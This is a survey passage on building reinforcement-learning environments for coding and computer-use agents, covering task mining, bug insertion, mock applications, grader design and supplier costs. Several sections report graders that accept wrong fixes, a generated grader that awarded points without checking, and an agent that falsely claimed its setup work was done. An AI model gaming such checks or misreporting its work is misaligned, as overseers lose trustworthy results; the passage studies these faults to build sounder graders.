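Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks have ambiguous instructions, environments that do not match the stated requirements, or tests that do not match the instruction. They built a model judge to find these faults and concluded that their collection was about as good as SWE-rebench, an earlier, much smaller collection. The judge matched human labels on only 78.7 percent of examples, so this comparison is rough.

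To test the tasks in training, the team had a large model attempt them and kept 500,000 successful trajectories. Training on these raised a model with 80 billion parameters from 50.3 to over 61 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 31 to over 46 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine languages other than Python. The larger gain outside Python fits the mix of languages in the collection. Reinforcement learning, with the script's result as the reward, raised a model with 30 billion parameters from about 32 percent to a peak of 42.0 percent on the multilingual benchmark. The team also used the method on its flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The team reports no score for that model without the new environments, so their contribution is unknown.

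### Putting bugs into working code

Environments can be expensive to build. *Change2Task* (2026) cites a collection of 45,320 that cost about $891,000, or nearly $20 each, and proposes spreading the cost by deriving several tasks from each change. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had already spread the cost over far more tasks by building one environment for each of 128 Python projects and inserting hundreds of bugs into each project. This produced 50,137 tasks for about $1,360 and 20 hours of human work, although the $1,360 covered instructions for only 10,000 of them.

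Some of the bugs came from asking a language model to break a function. Others came from giving the model only a function's name and description and asking it to rewrite the body, which often introduced a bug by accident. A program also made random changes, such as deleting a condition or swapping an operator, and a model undid old pull requests in the current code. Some tasks combined several bugs. The pipeline then ran the project's tests and kept a bug only if it broke at least one, which about half did. The original code served as the reference solution, and a language model wrote the issue. The broken tests were already in the project, so an agent could run them unless the task builder hid them, whereas in a mined task the tests that determined success were usually added with the fix.

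The way a bug is created affects how useful it is for training. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on four types of bug separately, using 507 successful attempts for each. The model solved 9.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified after training on bugs made by undoing pull requests, 8.8 percent with bugs from rewritten functions, and 8.6 percent with bugs from random changes. The differences among these three are well within the margin of error. The model solved only 5.7 percent after training on bugs that were inserted deliberately.

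In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to insert bugs by showing it 13,407 real fixes in reverse. Software engineers compared the artificial bugs with real ones and judged the artificial bug more likely to occur in practice 56 percent of the time for one version of the method and 61 percent for the other. The tasks were also hard for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved 48 and 33 percent of those from the two versions, compared with 91.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified. However, a low pass rate doesn't prove that tasks are good training material, because agents also fail when the instruction is unclear or the tests are wrong.

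### Starting from commits

Developers fix many bugs that nobody reported in an issue. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, therefore started from commits, the changes saved in a project's history. They used each commit's own tests, or generated tests if it had none. A language model wrote the instruction from the change and the output of the failing tests, which they included because real bug reports often contain such output. This gave them 8,135 tasks. Training on 400 trajectories with real issues led to a score of 28.0 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for 400 trajectories with generated issues, so real issues seem fairly easy to replace with generated ones.

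Good tests are scarce. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran tests before and after 102,582 changes from merged pull requests and kept a change only if it made a failing test pass and broke no passing tests. Only 2,308 changes, or 2.2 percent, qualified. In 74.5 percent of cases no test improved, and most of the rest failed while running the tests. The code formatter black yielded no tasks from 294 candidates. One candidate improved black for users by preserving a file's line endings, but the only test that ran on both versions did not detect the improvement.

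Liang and colleagues saved storage by using one environment for all changes made to a project in the same quarter of a year. The environments took up 639 gigabytes, compared with an estimated 30.8 terabytes if each candidate had had its own.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, dealt with the shortage of tests by having agents write them. Their collection, Scale-SWE, contains 100,000 tasks from 5,200 Python projects, selected from 6 million pull requests. One agent builds the environment, another writes and runs tests, and a third writes the instruction. The third sees the tests, so it can mention any new function they call. The pipeline also deletes later project history because it contains the fix. Four senior doctoral students checked 100 tasks and found 94 valid.

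The table compares the collections. "Attempts" is the number of successful trajectories used for imitation, and the scores are percentages on SWE-bench Verified before and after training.

| Collection | Tasks | Real | Written by a model or program | Attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Code, fix, issue, tests | Nothing | 491 | 7.0 | 20.6 |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | Code, tests | Bug, issue | 5,016 | 6.8 | 40.2 |
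| R2E-Gym | 8,135 | Code, fix, some tests | Issue, other tests | 3,321 | 7.0 | 34.4 |
| SWE-Next | 2,308 | Code, fix, tests | Issue | 3,693 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Scale-SWE | 100,000 | Code, fix | Issue, tests | 71,498 | 22.0 | 64.0 |
| SWE-Universe | 807,693 | Code, fix, issue, most tests | Grading script, some tests | 500,000 | 50.3 | over 61 |

These scores can't be used to rank the collections, because the projects used different starting models and different models to produce the attempts. When Zhao and colleagues ran SWE-Gym through their own pipeline in 2026, the trained model scored 54.8 percent, compared with 20.6 percent in 2024. The tasks were the same, so the difference must come from the starting model and the quality and number of the attempts.

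The same pipeline gave 54.6 percent with SWE-smith and 64.0 percent with Scale-SWE. Zhao and colleagues conclude that real data is inherently more effective than synthetic data, but their evidence is mixed. SWE-Gym matched SWE-smith with a twentieth as many tasks, which favors real bugs. However, Scale-SWE's tests and instructions are synthetic, and it draws on 5,200 projects, compared with 11 for SWE-Gym and 128 for SWE-smith, so variety could explain its lead just as well as realism. In a closer comparison, Liang and colleagues trained models on 400 attempts by the same model at tasks from SWE-Next and from R2E-Gym. The trained models scored 8.2 and 7.8 percent, a difference of two tasks out of 500.

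### Tests that accept the fix but misjudge other solutions

Checking a grader on the old code and the developer's fix covers only two of the many programs an agent might write. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated this check on 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, and 17,861 passed. An agent then wrote plausible but wrong fixes and ran the tests on them. In 5,351 tasks, 30% of those that had passed, a wrong fix earned full reward. After further checks, Liu and colleagues kept 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 whose instructions they had to rewrite because the tests required something the issue never mentioned. This result is much worse than 94 valid tasks out of 100. The samples differ, but trying to fool a test probably also reveals more flaws than reading it.

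They then strengthened the tests for 4,889 of the loose tasks and trained one model with the old tests and one with the new. After 200 updates, the model with stronger tests scored 59.1 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The other model had not scored above 55.5 percent after 350 updates. Each figure comes from a single run, but both models trained on the same tasks, so the stronger tests probably caused the difference.

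SWE-Gym also has the opposite fault, in that some of its tests require something that neither the issue nor the code reveals. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models from two companies check each test for this fault. They confirmed a suspected fault only if the test, when run, rejected a reasonable alternative fix. Of 2,001 tasks, 55 percent had a test with a confirmed fault. In one pandas task, the issue asks for a warning without giving its wording, but the test requires the developer's exact sentence, so training on the task rewards an agent for guessing that sentence.

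A pass rate of zero can be a sign of these faults. In a sample of the original tasks, 74 percent of those that a small model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. Dropping the unsolved tasks removes many bad graders, but those tasks had almost no influence on training anyway. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes passes remain and do influence training. Zhang and colleagues trained on equally large sets of original and audited tasks with similar pass rates. Over three runs, the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Dropping the unsolved tasks gave no such gain on average.

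### Terminal tasks written from scratch

Project histories contain few everyday terminal jobs, such as sorting log files or compressing a folder. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated such tasks in *Endless Terminals* without human examples or existing repositories. A language model receives a random category, difficulty and situation, and writes an instruction and hidden notes on the exact files and results expected. It then writes tests for the starting state and builds a container, with up to three rounds of corrections if the tests fail. Next, it writes the grader from the hidden notes, and the pipeline checks that the untouched starting state fails.

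Finally, OpenAI's o3 model attempts each task 16 times, and the pipeline keeps a task if at least one attempt succeeds. This removed about half of the tasks and left 3,255. The filter shows that the kept tasks are possible, but it discards sound tasks that are too hard for o3. It would not catch a grader that accepts bad work, because the pipeline would count a false success as proof that the task is solvable.

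The software tools are real, but the files, instructions, tests and situations are synthetic. Gandhi and colleagues trained three small models with PPO, using a single reward of 1 or 0 for each attempt. The table shows success rates before and after training on held-out generated tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of human-written terminal tasks.

| Model | Generated tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
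|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, already trained on terminal examples | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

The gains were large on generated tasks but small on the human-written benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. The Qwen2.5-7B model's gain there amounts to about one of the 89 tasks. On 39 percent of the tasks it never solved, the best model repeated the same commands in a loop. Many of the other unsolved tasks needed specialized knowledge, such as bioinformatics, that a model would not learn from practice with files and logs.

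Later collections are larger or more demanding. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) assembles 490,000 terminal tasks, nearly half of them converted from existing mathematics and coding problems. *Tmax* (2026) describes a generator that varies the difficulty and other features of its tasks. *T1* (2026) uses 15,000 longer tasks, such as finding which of hundreds of commits introduced a defect and then repairing it. Its graders report each check separately, which allows partial scores.

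### What mined tasks leave out

Mining favors small changes. Liang and colleagues typically dropped changes that touched more than five files or 200 lines outside the tests, and SWE-Universe's filters also removed large ones. Tasks built from small changes take less time to run and are easier to grade, but the limits exclude most work that reorganizes a program.

By the time a pull request is merged, developers have also made the main decisions, such as whether to change the behavior at all or which of two interfaces to offer. The tests may enforce these choices even if the agent's instruction omits them. About a fifth of the faulty tasks that Zhang and colleagues found in SWE-Gym involved an arbitrary design choice. An agent can learn from tasks built from merged pull requests to match a developer's decision, but not to weigh the alternatives.

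Behavioral tests also reveal little about whether the next programmer can work with the code. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) gives the example of an addition function that has to handle several types of number. One agent pasted in a separate copy of the code for each type and passed every functional test. Each new type would need another copy, but only a separate check of the code's structure caught the problem. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) uses pairs of tasks in which the second builds on code from the first, and reports that agents' confusing choices in the first task can cause failures in the second. Ordinary mined tasks end when the tests pass, so the agent never has to extend its own work.

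Specialized software has further requirements that a project's tests may not cover. *InfraDev* (2026) tests agents on software for running AI models across many chips. A pull request's own tests and description proved unreliable for grading, and the researchers had to write the hidden tests and the instruction together. The best agent solved fewer than 40% of the tasks. Agents most often wrote code that did not fit the surrounding program, and they rarely measured whether a change saved the memory or time it was supposed to. Experts still choose every pull request by hand, and one attempt can occupy eight graphics processors for two and a half hours.

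R2E-Gym and Scale-SWE generate tests for code that had none, so that tasks can be mined from it too. But the test writer assumes the existing fix is correct, so the tests may require incidental details of that fix. Other parts of a programmer's job produce no behavior to test, including reviewing a colleague's change, documenting a system, choosing which open bug to fix first, and judging whether a project's maintainers would merge a patch.

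## Building simulated applications and desktop tasks

Coding tasks can be built from public pull requests, but there is no similar public record for office software, such as spreadsheets saved before and after a fix with a test that distinguishes the two versions. To build office tasks in large numbers, developers have to create the starting state, the instruction and the grader themselves. For website tasks, they usually have to build the application too.

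In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 94 imitation websites, or *mocks*, modeled on products such as Slack, Gmail, Jira and Salesforce, because live websites are poorly suited to training. A live site requires a login and may block an agent that sends too many requests. Sixteen attempts at one task need identical starting points, but the first attempt changes the account and the developer cannot reset the site. The developer also cannot fill an inbox with the messages a task requires or read the site's database after an attempt.

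### What a simulated application has to offer

Each mock keeps its data in a structured record that outside programs can read and change. Before an attempt, a setup script writes the starting state into that record. This lets one application support many tasks. A mail application, for example, can open with an empty inbox, unanswered messages about a project deadline, or a large backlog. After the attempt, the grader requests the starting state, the current state and a list of the differences. It could, for example, give a quarter of the points if a channel's name is now "engineering". The list leaves out fields that change when an agent only views something, such as the time it last viewed a page. A reset command restores the default data.

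Every request also includes a session identifier, and the mock stores each session's data separately. Many attempts can therefore use the same running copy at once without one attempt's changes appearing in another.

Wang and colleagues chose the applications from a US database of occupations and from Anthropic's figures on software use, then had three agents build a simulated version of each. The first agent researches the real product and writes a specification, and the second writes the code. The third clicks every control in a browser and reports faults until no serious ones remain. A typical simulated application has about 5,700 lines of code and 14 distinct pages.

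### Keeping the grader's author away from the solution

To generate tasks, a model first builds a tree of an application's features. The tree for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc has 147 features at its lowest level, such as number formats and conditional formatting. For each of these, the model writes task instructions and lists the files and data they require. The pipeline rejects instructions that closely resemble earlier ones.

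Two agents then turn each instruction into a task. The *Generator* writes one script that creates the starting state and another that creates the solved state, and runs them on two virtual machines. The *Discriminator* writes the grader. It can read the instruction and inspect the two finished states, but it cannot open the Generator's scripts or working folder.

This separation addresses a failure that occurs when one agent writes both the solution and the grader. The agent knows how it built the solved state, so its grader tends to check for traces of that construction instead of whether the task is done. Suppose the solution script puts a sales chart in cell D2. The same agent's grader might require a chart in D2, reject the same chart anywhere else, and never check the chart's data. In early versions, when the Discriminator could still read the scripts, Wang and colleagues found even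 cruder shortcuts. One grader set a variable called "chart_verified" to true without examining any chart, then awarded half the points because the variable was true.

The pipeline accepts a task only if both scripts run without errors, the solved state scores exactly 1, the starting state scores exactly 0, and the grader contains no pattern from a forbidden list. If any condition fails, the agents revise their work, for up to five rounds. In one task, an agent must store an optimistic and a pessimistic budget scenario in a workbook. The Generator's first solution put the pessimistic figures in both, and the grader gave it 0.65. The Discriminator reported which values were wrong, and the second version scored 1.

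The rule about the starting state would have rejected the first meeting grader described earlier, which gave 0.2 to an agent that did nothing. However, scoring only the starting and solved states doesn't catch every bad grader. For example, a grader that awards full points whenever a report file exists gives 0 to a starting state without the file and 1 to a solved state with it, but it would also give 1 to an empty file. The list of forbidden patterns covers this case, as well as points awarded without any check.

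Loose checks can still get through. In one task that Wang and colleagues print in full, the agent copies 50 expenses from a PDF into a spreadsheet and adds a column of formulas that multiply each amount by its exchange rate. The description awards 0.15 for these formulas, but the code accepts any formula in that column with a multiplication sign, so formulas that multiply the wrong cells would earn the same credit. The two agents also share more than the instruction. In the same task, the Generator saved its solution under a different file name from the one the instruction requires, and the grader accepts either name. This does little harm here, but it shows that a grader can be fitted to one particular solution even when its author never reads the solution script.

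### Votes and trial attempts

Tasks that pass this loop go through two more filters. In the first, models from several companies or families review the instruction, the two states and the grader, then vote on whether to keep, reword or drop the task. This stage removed about 3,100 tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempts each remaining task several times. The program grader and a model judge that looks at the final screenshot both score every attempt. The pipeline keeps a task if both success rates lie between 0 and 1 and are close to each other. It removes tasks that the model always fails and keeps only some of those that the model completes immediately. If the two scores disagree, the task goes back to the Discriminator, because the grader may be too narrow or the instruction too vague. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks.

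Together the filters removed about 12 percent of the tasks that reached them. Some of the removed tasks were probably sound but too hard for the model, as with the terminal tasks that Gandhi and colleagues filtered with o3. The filters rely on reviewers and ordinary attempts at the tasks. Unlike Liu and colleagues' audit of coding tasks, they do not include an agent that deliberately tries to earn the reward with wrong work.

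### What training on CUA-Gym achieved

The finished collection has 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, which are 16 desktop applications and the 94 mocks. Most of the environments are websites, but the categories that involve a mock contain about 4,400 tasks, or 14 percent. Spreadsheets, documents and presentations make up most of the rest.

Wang and colleagues trained two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family on 10,858 of the tasks. They first trained the models to imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning with GSPO, in which the models made 16 attempts per task on a pool of 2,000 virtual machines. The table shows success rates before training and after both stages. OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of OSWorld.

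| Model | OSWorld-Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 54.5% → 62.1% | 40.8% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 62.2% → 72.6% | 54.0% → 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, for comparison | 72.9% | 65.6% |

After training, the smaller model did about as well on OSWorld-Verified as the larger model had before training. Imitation does not explain this gain, because the smaller model scored about 53 percent after the imitation stage, slightly below its starting score. The larger model finished with the same score as the model whose attempts it had imitated.

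These tasks are new, but the software is largely familiar because OSWorld also uses programs such as LibreOffice and VS Code. The smaller model's largest gains came in spreadsheets, VS Code and tasks that span several applications. WebArena is a better test of unfamiliar software because its sites are not among the 94 mocks, and the gains there were much smaller. Wang and colleagues ran each of their largest experiments with one random seed, so the 2.0-point gain on WebArena is especially uncertain.

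Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on sets of about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, starting from the same imitation-trained model. Training on the largest set produced the highest score on OSWorld-Verified, and the score had not leveled off when training ended. With the two smaller sets, scores leveled off closer to the starting point. Scores rose without the sudden collapses that exploitable graders can cause, which they take as a sign that the graders were sound. This evidence is indirect, because scores can also rise steadily while an agent exploits a loose check.

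A separate experiment tested whether more environments help. It trained agents to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of using reinforcement learning, which would have cost too much.

| Setting | Environments | Trajectories per environment | Total trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Mid | 80 | 38 | 3,000 |
| Broad | 80 | 75 | 6,000 |

Increasing the number of environments from 10 to 80, with the same total number of trajectories, modestly improved scores on OSWorld-Verified. Doubling the trajectories across the same 80 environments improved them substantially more. Wang and colleagues conclude that more trajectories cannot substitute for more environments, but the experiment cannot establish this because they did not train a model on 6,000 trajectories from 10 environments. The result suggests that variety helps somewhat. It may understate the benefit, since the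 environments came from the pool of mock websites and the test used desktop software.

With reinforcement learning, the agents also came to take more actions per turn. The average rose from about one to between 1.4 and 1.9, which shortened attempts by 33 to 45 percent at the same level of performance. An agent might open the File menu, choose Export and select PDF without waiting for a new screenshot. No grader rewarded speed directly, but each attempt had a limited number of turns, so attempts that combined predictable actions were more likely to finish and earn points. Combining actions can also cause mistakes. In one attempt on an imitation of Shopify, the agent edited a product description, pressed Ctrl+S and clicked the page's Save button in a single turn. The shortcut opened the browser's save dialog, and the agent needed another turn to close it and save the product.

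### Letting one agent write the task and the grader

*SCALECUA* instead divides the work among three roles. A *proposer* explores a running desktop in a container and writes both the task and its grader. A *judger* reads them to see whether the instruction is clear and the grader's logic makes sense. A *checker* then tries the task in the container, which can reveal that the goal is unreachable or that the grader returns the wrong verdict. Their findings go back to the proposer for another round.

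This arrangement relies more than CUA-Gym's on trying the task and less on separating the grader's author from the solution. Neither project compared the two arrangements, so it is unclear which produces better graders. The expert review of *SCALECUA*'s graders described earlier suggests that many errors remain even after other agents check the graders.

*SCALECUA* also adjusts task difficulty based on a partly trained agent's attempts. When the agent fails a task, the system finds the first step where the agent went wrong and splits the task into easier ones, each with its own starting state and grader. When the agent succeeds at several similar tasks, such as edits to the same spreadsheet, the system joins them into one longer task, though this may make the work longer without making it harder.

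The system produced more than 24,000 tasks and nearly 3,000 refined ones for reinforcement learning. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 68.7 percent on OSWorld. Part of the progress came from keeping only the most recent screenshots and replacing older ones with text, which made training 2.83 times as fast as treating every step as a separate example.

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) goes furthest in having agents produce their own harder tasks. Each environment is a small database with functions that read or change it, and has no screen. In one example, set in a day spa, the agent can list services and therapists and book an appointment. One agent, the *synthesizer*, invents the business and writes the data, the functions, the instruction, a solution and the grader. As in CUA-Gym, the grader must return 0 for the starting database and 1 after the solution has run,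 but here the same agent writes both the solution and the grader.

A second model, GPT-5 mini, acts as the solver and attempts the task 20 times. The synthesizer starts with an easy task, which the solver must pass at least 80 percent of the time. It then makes four harder versions by adding records, conditions, irrelevant functions or spelling mistakes. Each version has a target range for the solver's pass rate, which is 0 to 20 percent for the hardest. In the day spa domain, the database grew from 10 records to 184, and the shortest solution from 3 steps to 8. The whole collection has 4,504 tasks in 1,040 such domains.

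Difficulty measured with one model does not carry over well to a stronger one. On the hardest level, GPT-5 mini had an average pass rate of 25 percent, while the stronger GLM-5.1 averaged 79 percent, with a median of 98 percent. Prime Intellect plans to use the hardest tasks as starting points for new ones and test them against stronger models.

As with coding tasks, a low pass rate can come from a questionable grader. In the hardest day-spa task, a pregnant customer asks for a massage with soft pressure. Most failed attempts booked the "Prenatal Massage", which the database lists as medium pressure. Prime Intellect says the correct choice is the "Couples Massage", because its pressure is light. This answer matches the database, but a real customer might have preferred the prenatal massage, or at least wanted to be asked.

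In an early test, reinforcement learning raised one model's average reward on the collection from 30 percent to about 70 percent. After another model was trained to imitate 4,417 attempts by GLM-5.1, its score on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of using software functions, rose from 18.9 to 52.3 percent. That model had previously only been pretrained, so part of the gain probably came from learning the format of function calls.

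### Using real software

Imitating an application is unnecessary if the real one can run in isolation. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) started with about 16,600 applications used in US occupations and estimated how much economic output depends on each. Only about 3,400 qualified, because the software had to be free, run without an online account, have a graphical interface, and need no hardware that the team could not simulate. They built environments for only 200 programs, including medical imaging and accounting software, because their computing budget was limited.

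When an important product did not qualify, they used the closest alternative that did. The agent therefore practices on real software, but often not on the product people in that job use. A mock, by contrast, can resemble the popular product but only approximate how it works.

One agent installs and configures each program, finds realistic data and takes screenshots as evidence. Working alone, this agent often claimed success while the program still showed a setup wizard or contained placeholder data. A second agent therefore compares the evidence with a checklist and sends back a list of faults. A strong model then writes a few example tasks for each program, and a cheaper model uses them to write many more, bringing the total to over 10,000.

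Covering many applications makes grading code harder to write, because each of the 200 applications stores its data differently. Aggarwal and colleagues instead use a model judge with a checklist of weighted subtasks. The setup scripts also give the judge facts that the agent cannot see, such as the true location of a tumor in a set of scans. The judge can then check a medical answer without finding the tumor itself, although it may still misread a screenshot.

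They used the tasks to train a model with 2 billion parameters to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, not for reinforcement learning. The smaller model outperformed models twice its size and improved as the training set covered more programs. The collection's hardest tasks, one for each program, often take more than 500 steps. The best model they tested passed 27.5 percent.

*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, uses real software as the standard for grading. The agent can operate a running application and must write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests record what the original does, such as the text that appears after a click, then repeat the same actions on the copy. Each test must first pass on the original, so the builder does not need to work out the right answer in advance. Other tests compare colors and layout visually. The agent may use any programming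 language or design, and its score is the share of tests that the copy passes.

For training, Alibaba kept 35,000 high-scoring attempts by its model Qwen3.8-Max, with 7,000 each from Ubuntu, macOS, Windows, Android and the web. Two models trained to imitate these attempts improved on five other benchmarks of coding and computer use, by up to 17.9 points. That figure compares the last checkpoint with the first one measured during training, not with the model before training. The method also gives agents practice in only one kind of work. To rebuild an expense application, an agent has to explore it closely, but it doesn't have to decide whether an expense should be approved.

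### Repairing generated websites

A generated website can look convincing even when its tasks are impossible to complete. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model create 500 websites for shopping, banking, healthcare and three other areas, with 6,842 tasks. Before any repair, only 48.6 percent of the tasks could be completed. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, such as dead links, prices that differed between pages, placeholder text and missing buttons.

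Simple rules for broken links and invalid data raised the share of feasible tasks to only 53.2 percent. The full method adds four model-based checkers, one of which searches for a working path through each task. A repair step then changes only the faulty part of the site. The full method raised the share to 94.8 percent and took about 18 minutes per site. People's success rate on the tasks rose from 36.9 to 91.4 percent, which confirms that problems with the websites had caused many of the original failures.

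Less common defects did the most harm. A missing submit button made success impossible for any agent, whereas invalid content appeared often but usually left the task possible. Under GRPO with all-or-nothing scores, an impossible task mostly wastes attempts. Zhang and colleagues used PPO with points for partial progress, so training on a broken site could also reward steps that could not lead to success.

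They trained a small network, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and tested it on three existing benchmarks. The WebArena column covers only tasks that the network could do from a page's text and structure.

| Training | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired websites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired websites, reward only for success | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
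| Repaired websites, rewards for partial progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

Repair clearly helped on the two simpler benchmarks, but its effect on WebArena was within the margin of error until Zhang and colleagues added rewards for progress. It is unclear how much repair would help a large language model, which has already learned what a checkout page should do and may be less easily misled by a broken one.

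The table below compares the six projects.

| Project | Software | Tasks | Grader | Main check on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 desktop applications, 94 mocks | 32,112 | Program by a separate agent | Start scores 0 and solution 1, then votes and trial attempts |
| *SCALECUA* | Desktop software in containers | Over 24,000 | Program by the task's author | One agent reviews the task, another tries it |
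| Prime Intellect | 1,040 small databases with functions | 4,504 | Program by the task's author | Start scores 0 and solution 1, then another model's pass rate |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 200 real programs | Over 10,000 | Model judge with hidden facts | Second agent audits screenshots and logs |
| *RECREATIONWORLD* | Open-source applications on five platforms | 250 in its benchmark | Tests recorded from the original | Every test must pass on the original |
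| Zhang and colleagues | 500 generated websites | 6,842 before repair | Program checks of stored data | Search for a path that completes the task |

### How closely the copies match

A website can work consistently without behaving like any real product. Zhang and colleagues' sites follow general descriptions, such as that of a bank, so repairing them makes them usable but no closer to a particular bank's site. The mocks in CUA-Gym imitate named products, but the agent that tests them mainly compares each mock with a written specification and, where available, screenshots. Neither would reveal a product behavior that the specification left out.

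*RECREATIONWORLD* gives a rough idea of how well agents copy software. On its benchmark of 250 applications, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.1 percent overall, but its copies passed every programmatic test for only 7 applications (2.8 percent). Agents reproduced the fixed parts of an interface more reliably than its responses to actions or its calculations, and their programs were much smaller than the originals. The CUA-Gym mocks come from a similar process, so they probably also match the real products' appearance better than their behavior. However, a training environment doesn't need to copy everything. If a task is to change a product's supplier, the supplier field needs to work as it does in the real product, but a missing sales forecast matters little.

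Wang and colleagues deliberately removed logins, filled the mocks with invented data, and replaced payments, notifications and sharing between accounts with fixed responses. Their imitation of Slack does not show who is online or enforce an administrator's rules. None of the mocks reproduces slow connections, rate limits or rare server failures. An agent trained on them gets no practice with a session that expires halfway through a form, or with a payment that may or may not have gone through.

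Live websites are unsuitable for training partly because of logins and rate limits. The mocks therefore omit some of the difficulties an agent will meet in real use. WebArena's sites are also copies, so the gains on WebArena don't measure how much this matters.

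## Paying for tasks and controlling their quality

Agents wrote nearly all the tasks in CUA-Gym, but the leading AI developers also pay people to write tasks. Someone who does a job knows its unwritten rules and which mistakes matter. A model that invents tasks from a list of software features may miss both.

### Who supplies the tasks

Barber and Denain's interviews in early 2026 covered four kinds of supplier: AI developers' own staff, specialized startups, older data-labeling firms, and the companies that make the software. A developer that builds its own tasks avoids paying a supplier's profit margin and keeps its training plans private. It may also employ the best experts, for instance in AI research. In-house teams still deal with outside suppliers. Anthropic's *Research Engineer* advertisement lists experience with outside vendors as a desired qualification for a job that includes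 designing new environments and improving the checks that catch reward hacking.

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 specialized startups, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. They believe Anthropic buys from more than a dozen of them, often as the first customer, so that competition will lower prices. They say OpenAI buys from fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and is hiring its own staff to rely less on outside firms.

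Older firms such as Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labeled data, can staff a large project faster than an AI developer could hire the people itself. Software engineers build the environment, while doctors, lawyers or accountants design the tasks and write the expected solutions and often the rubrics. These firms are also moving into the environment startups' business. According to Futurum Group's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training*, Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, is buying the environment startup Deeptune.

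A software company knows its own product's odd cases better than any imitator. Barber and Denain think partnerships such as OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe probably include help with environments or tasks, though the details are not public. By contrast, Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site, and Google has limited automated copying of Gmail. Google's limits make a realistic imitation harder for outsiders to build, while its own researchers have access to the real product.

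### What tasks cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees gave these prices. The website figure comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Kourabi and Patel's article.

| Purchase | Price in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One contract | $300,000 to $500,000 in some cases, often $1 million or more per quarter |
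| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

At the usual task prices, a $300,000 contract would buy between 150 and 1,500 tasks. The software adds less to the cost of each task than its price suggests, because one copy can support hundreds of tasks and be reused for later models. Spread over 200 tasks, a $20,000 website adds $100 per task and a $300,000 product adds $1,500.

Some tasks must cost more than $2,000 to produce. Mechanize, a startup that specializes in software engineering, assigns each task to one engineer for roughly a week. It advertises engineering salaries of $300,000 to $400,000, or about $5,800 to $7,700 a week before bonuses and other costs. To cover that, it has to charge well above the usual price or sell the same task to several developers.

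Newer figures describe the size of the market more than the price of a task. Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 percent came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Investors were still paying high prices for such suppliers, according to Deutscher's September report, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. An unknown share of that $500 million goes to environments, and Mercor's revenue also includes other kinds of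 expert work.

### From puzzles to office work

Demand has moved toward work that companies would pay for. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said that such tasks are easy to create but improve other abilities less. Another founder expected office workflows to "explode" during 2026, because they are valuable and their results are measurable. Coding tasks are also changing, and an agent may now work with a code editor, GitHub and the project tracker Linear instead of only repairing code until the tests pass. Kourabi and Patel describe tasks in which a colleague asks for a different feature over Slack when the agent is halfway through.

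Startups that raised money later in 2026 sell this kind of realism. Bespoke Labs builds simulated firms with large codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato pays professionals to recreate their own jobs in fields such as accounting and healthcare administration (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data for similar environments. However, a researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many suppliers have a model generate a buggy website, so a large number of useless environments are for sale.

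### Checking a task before and during training

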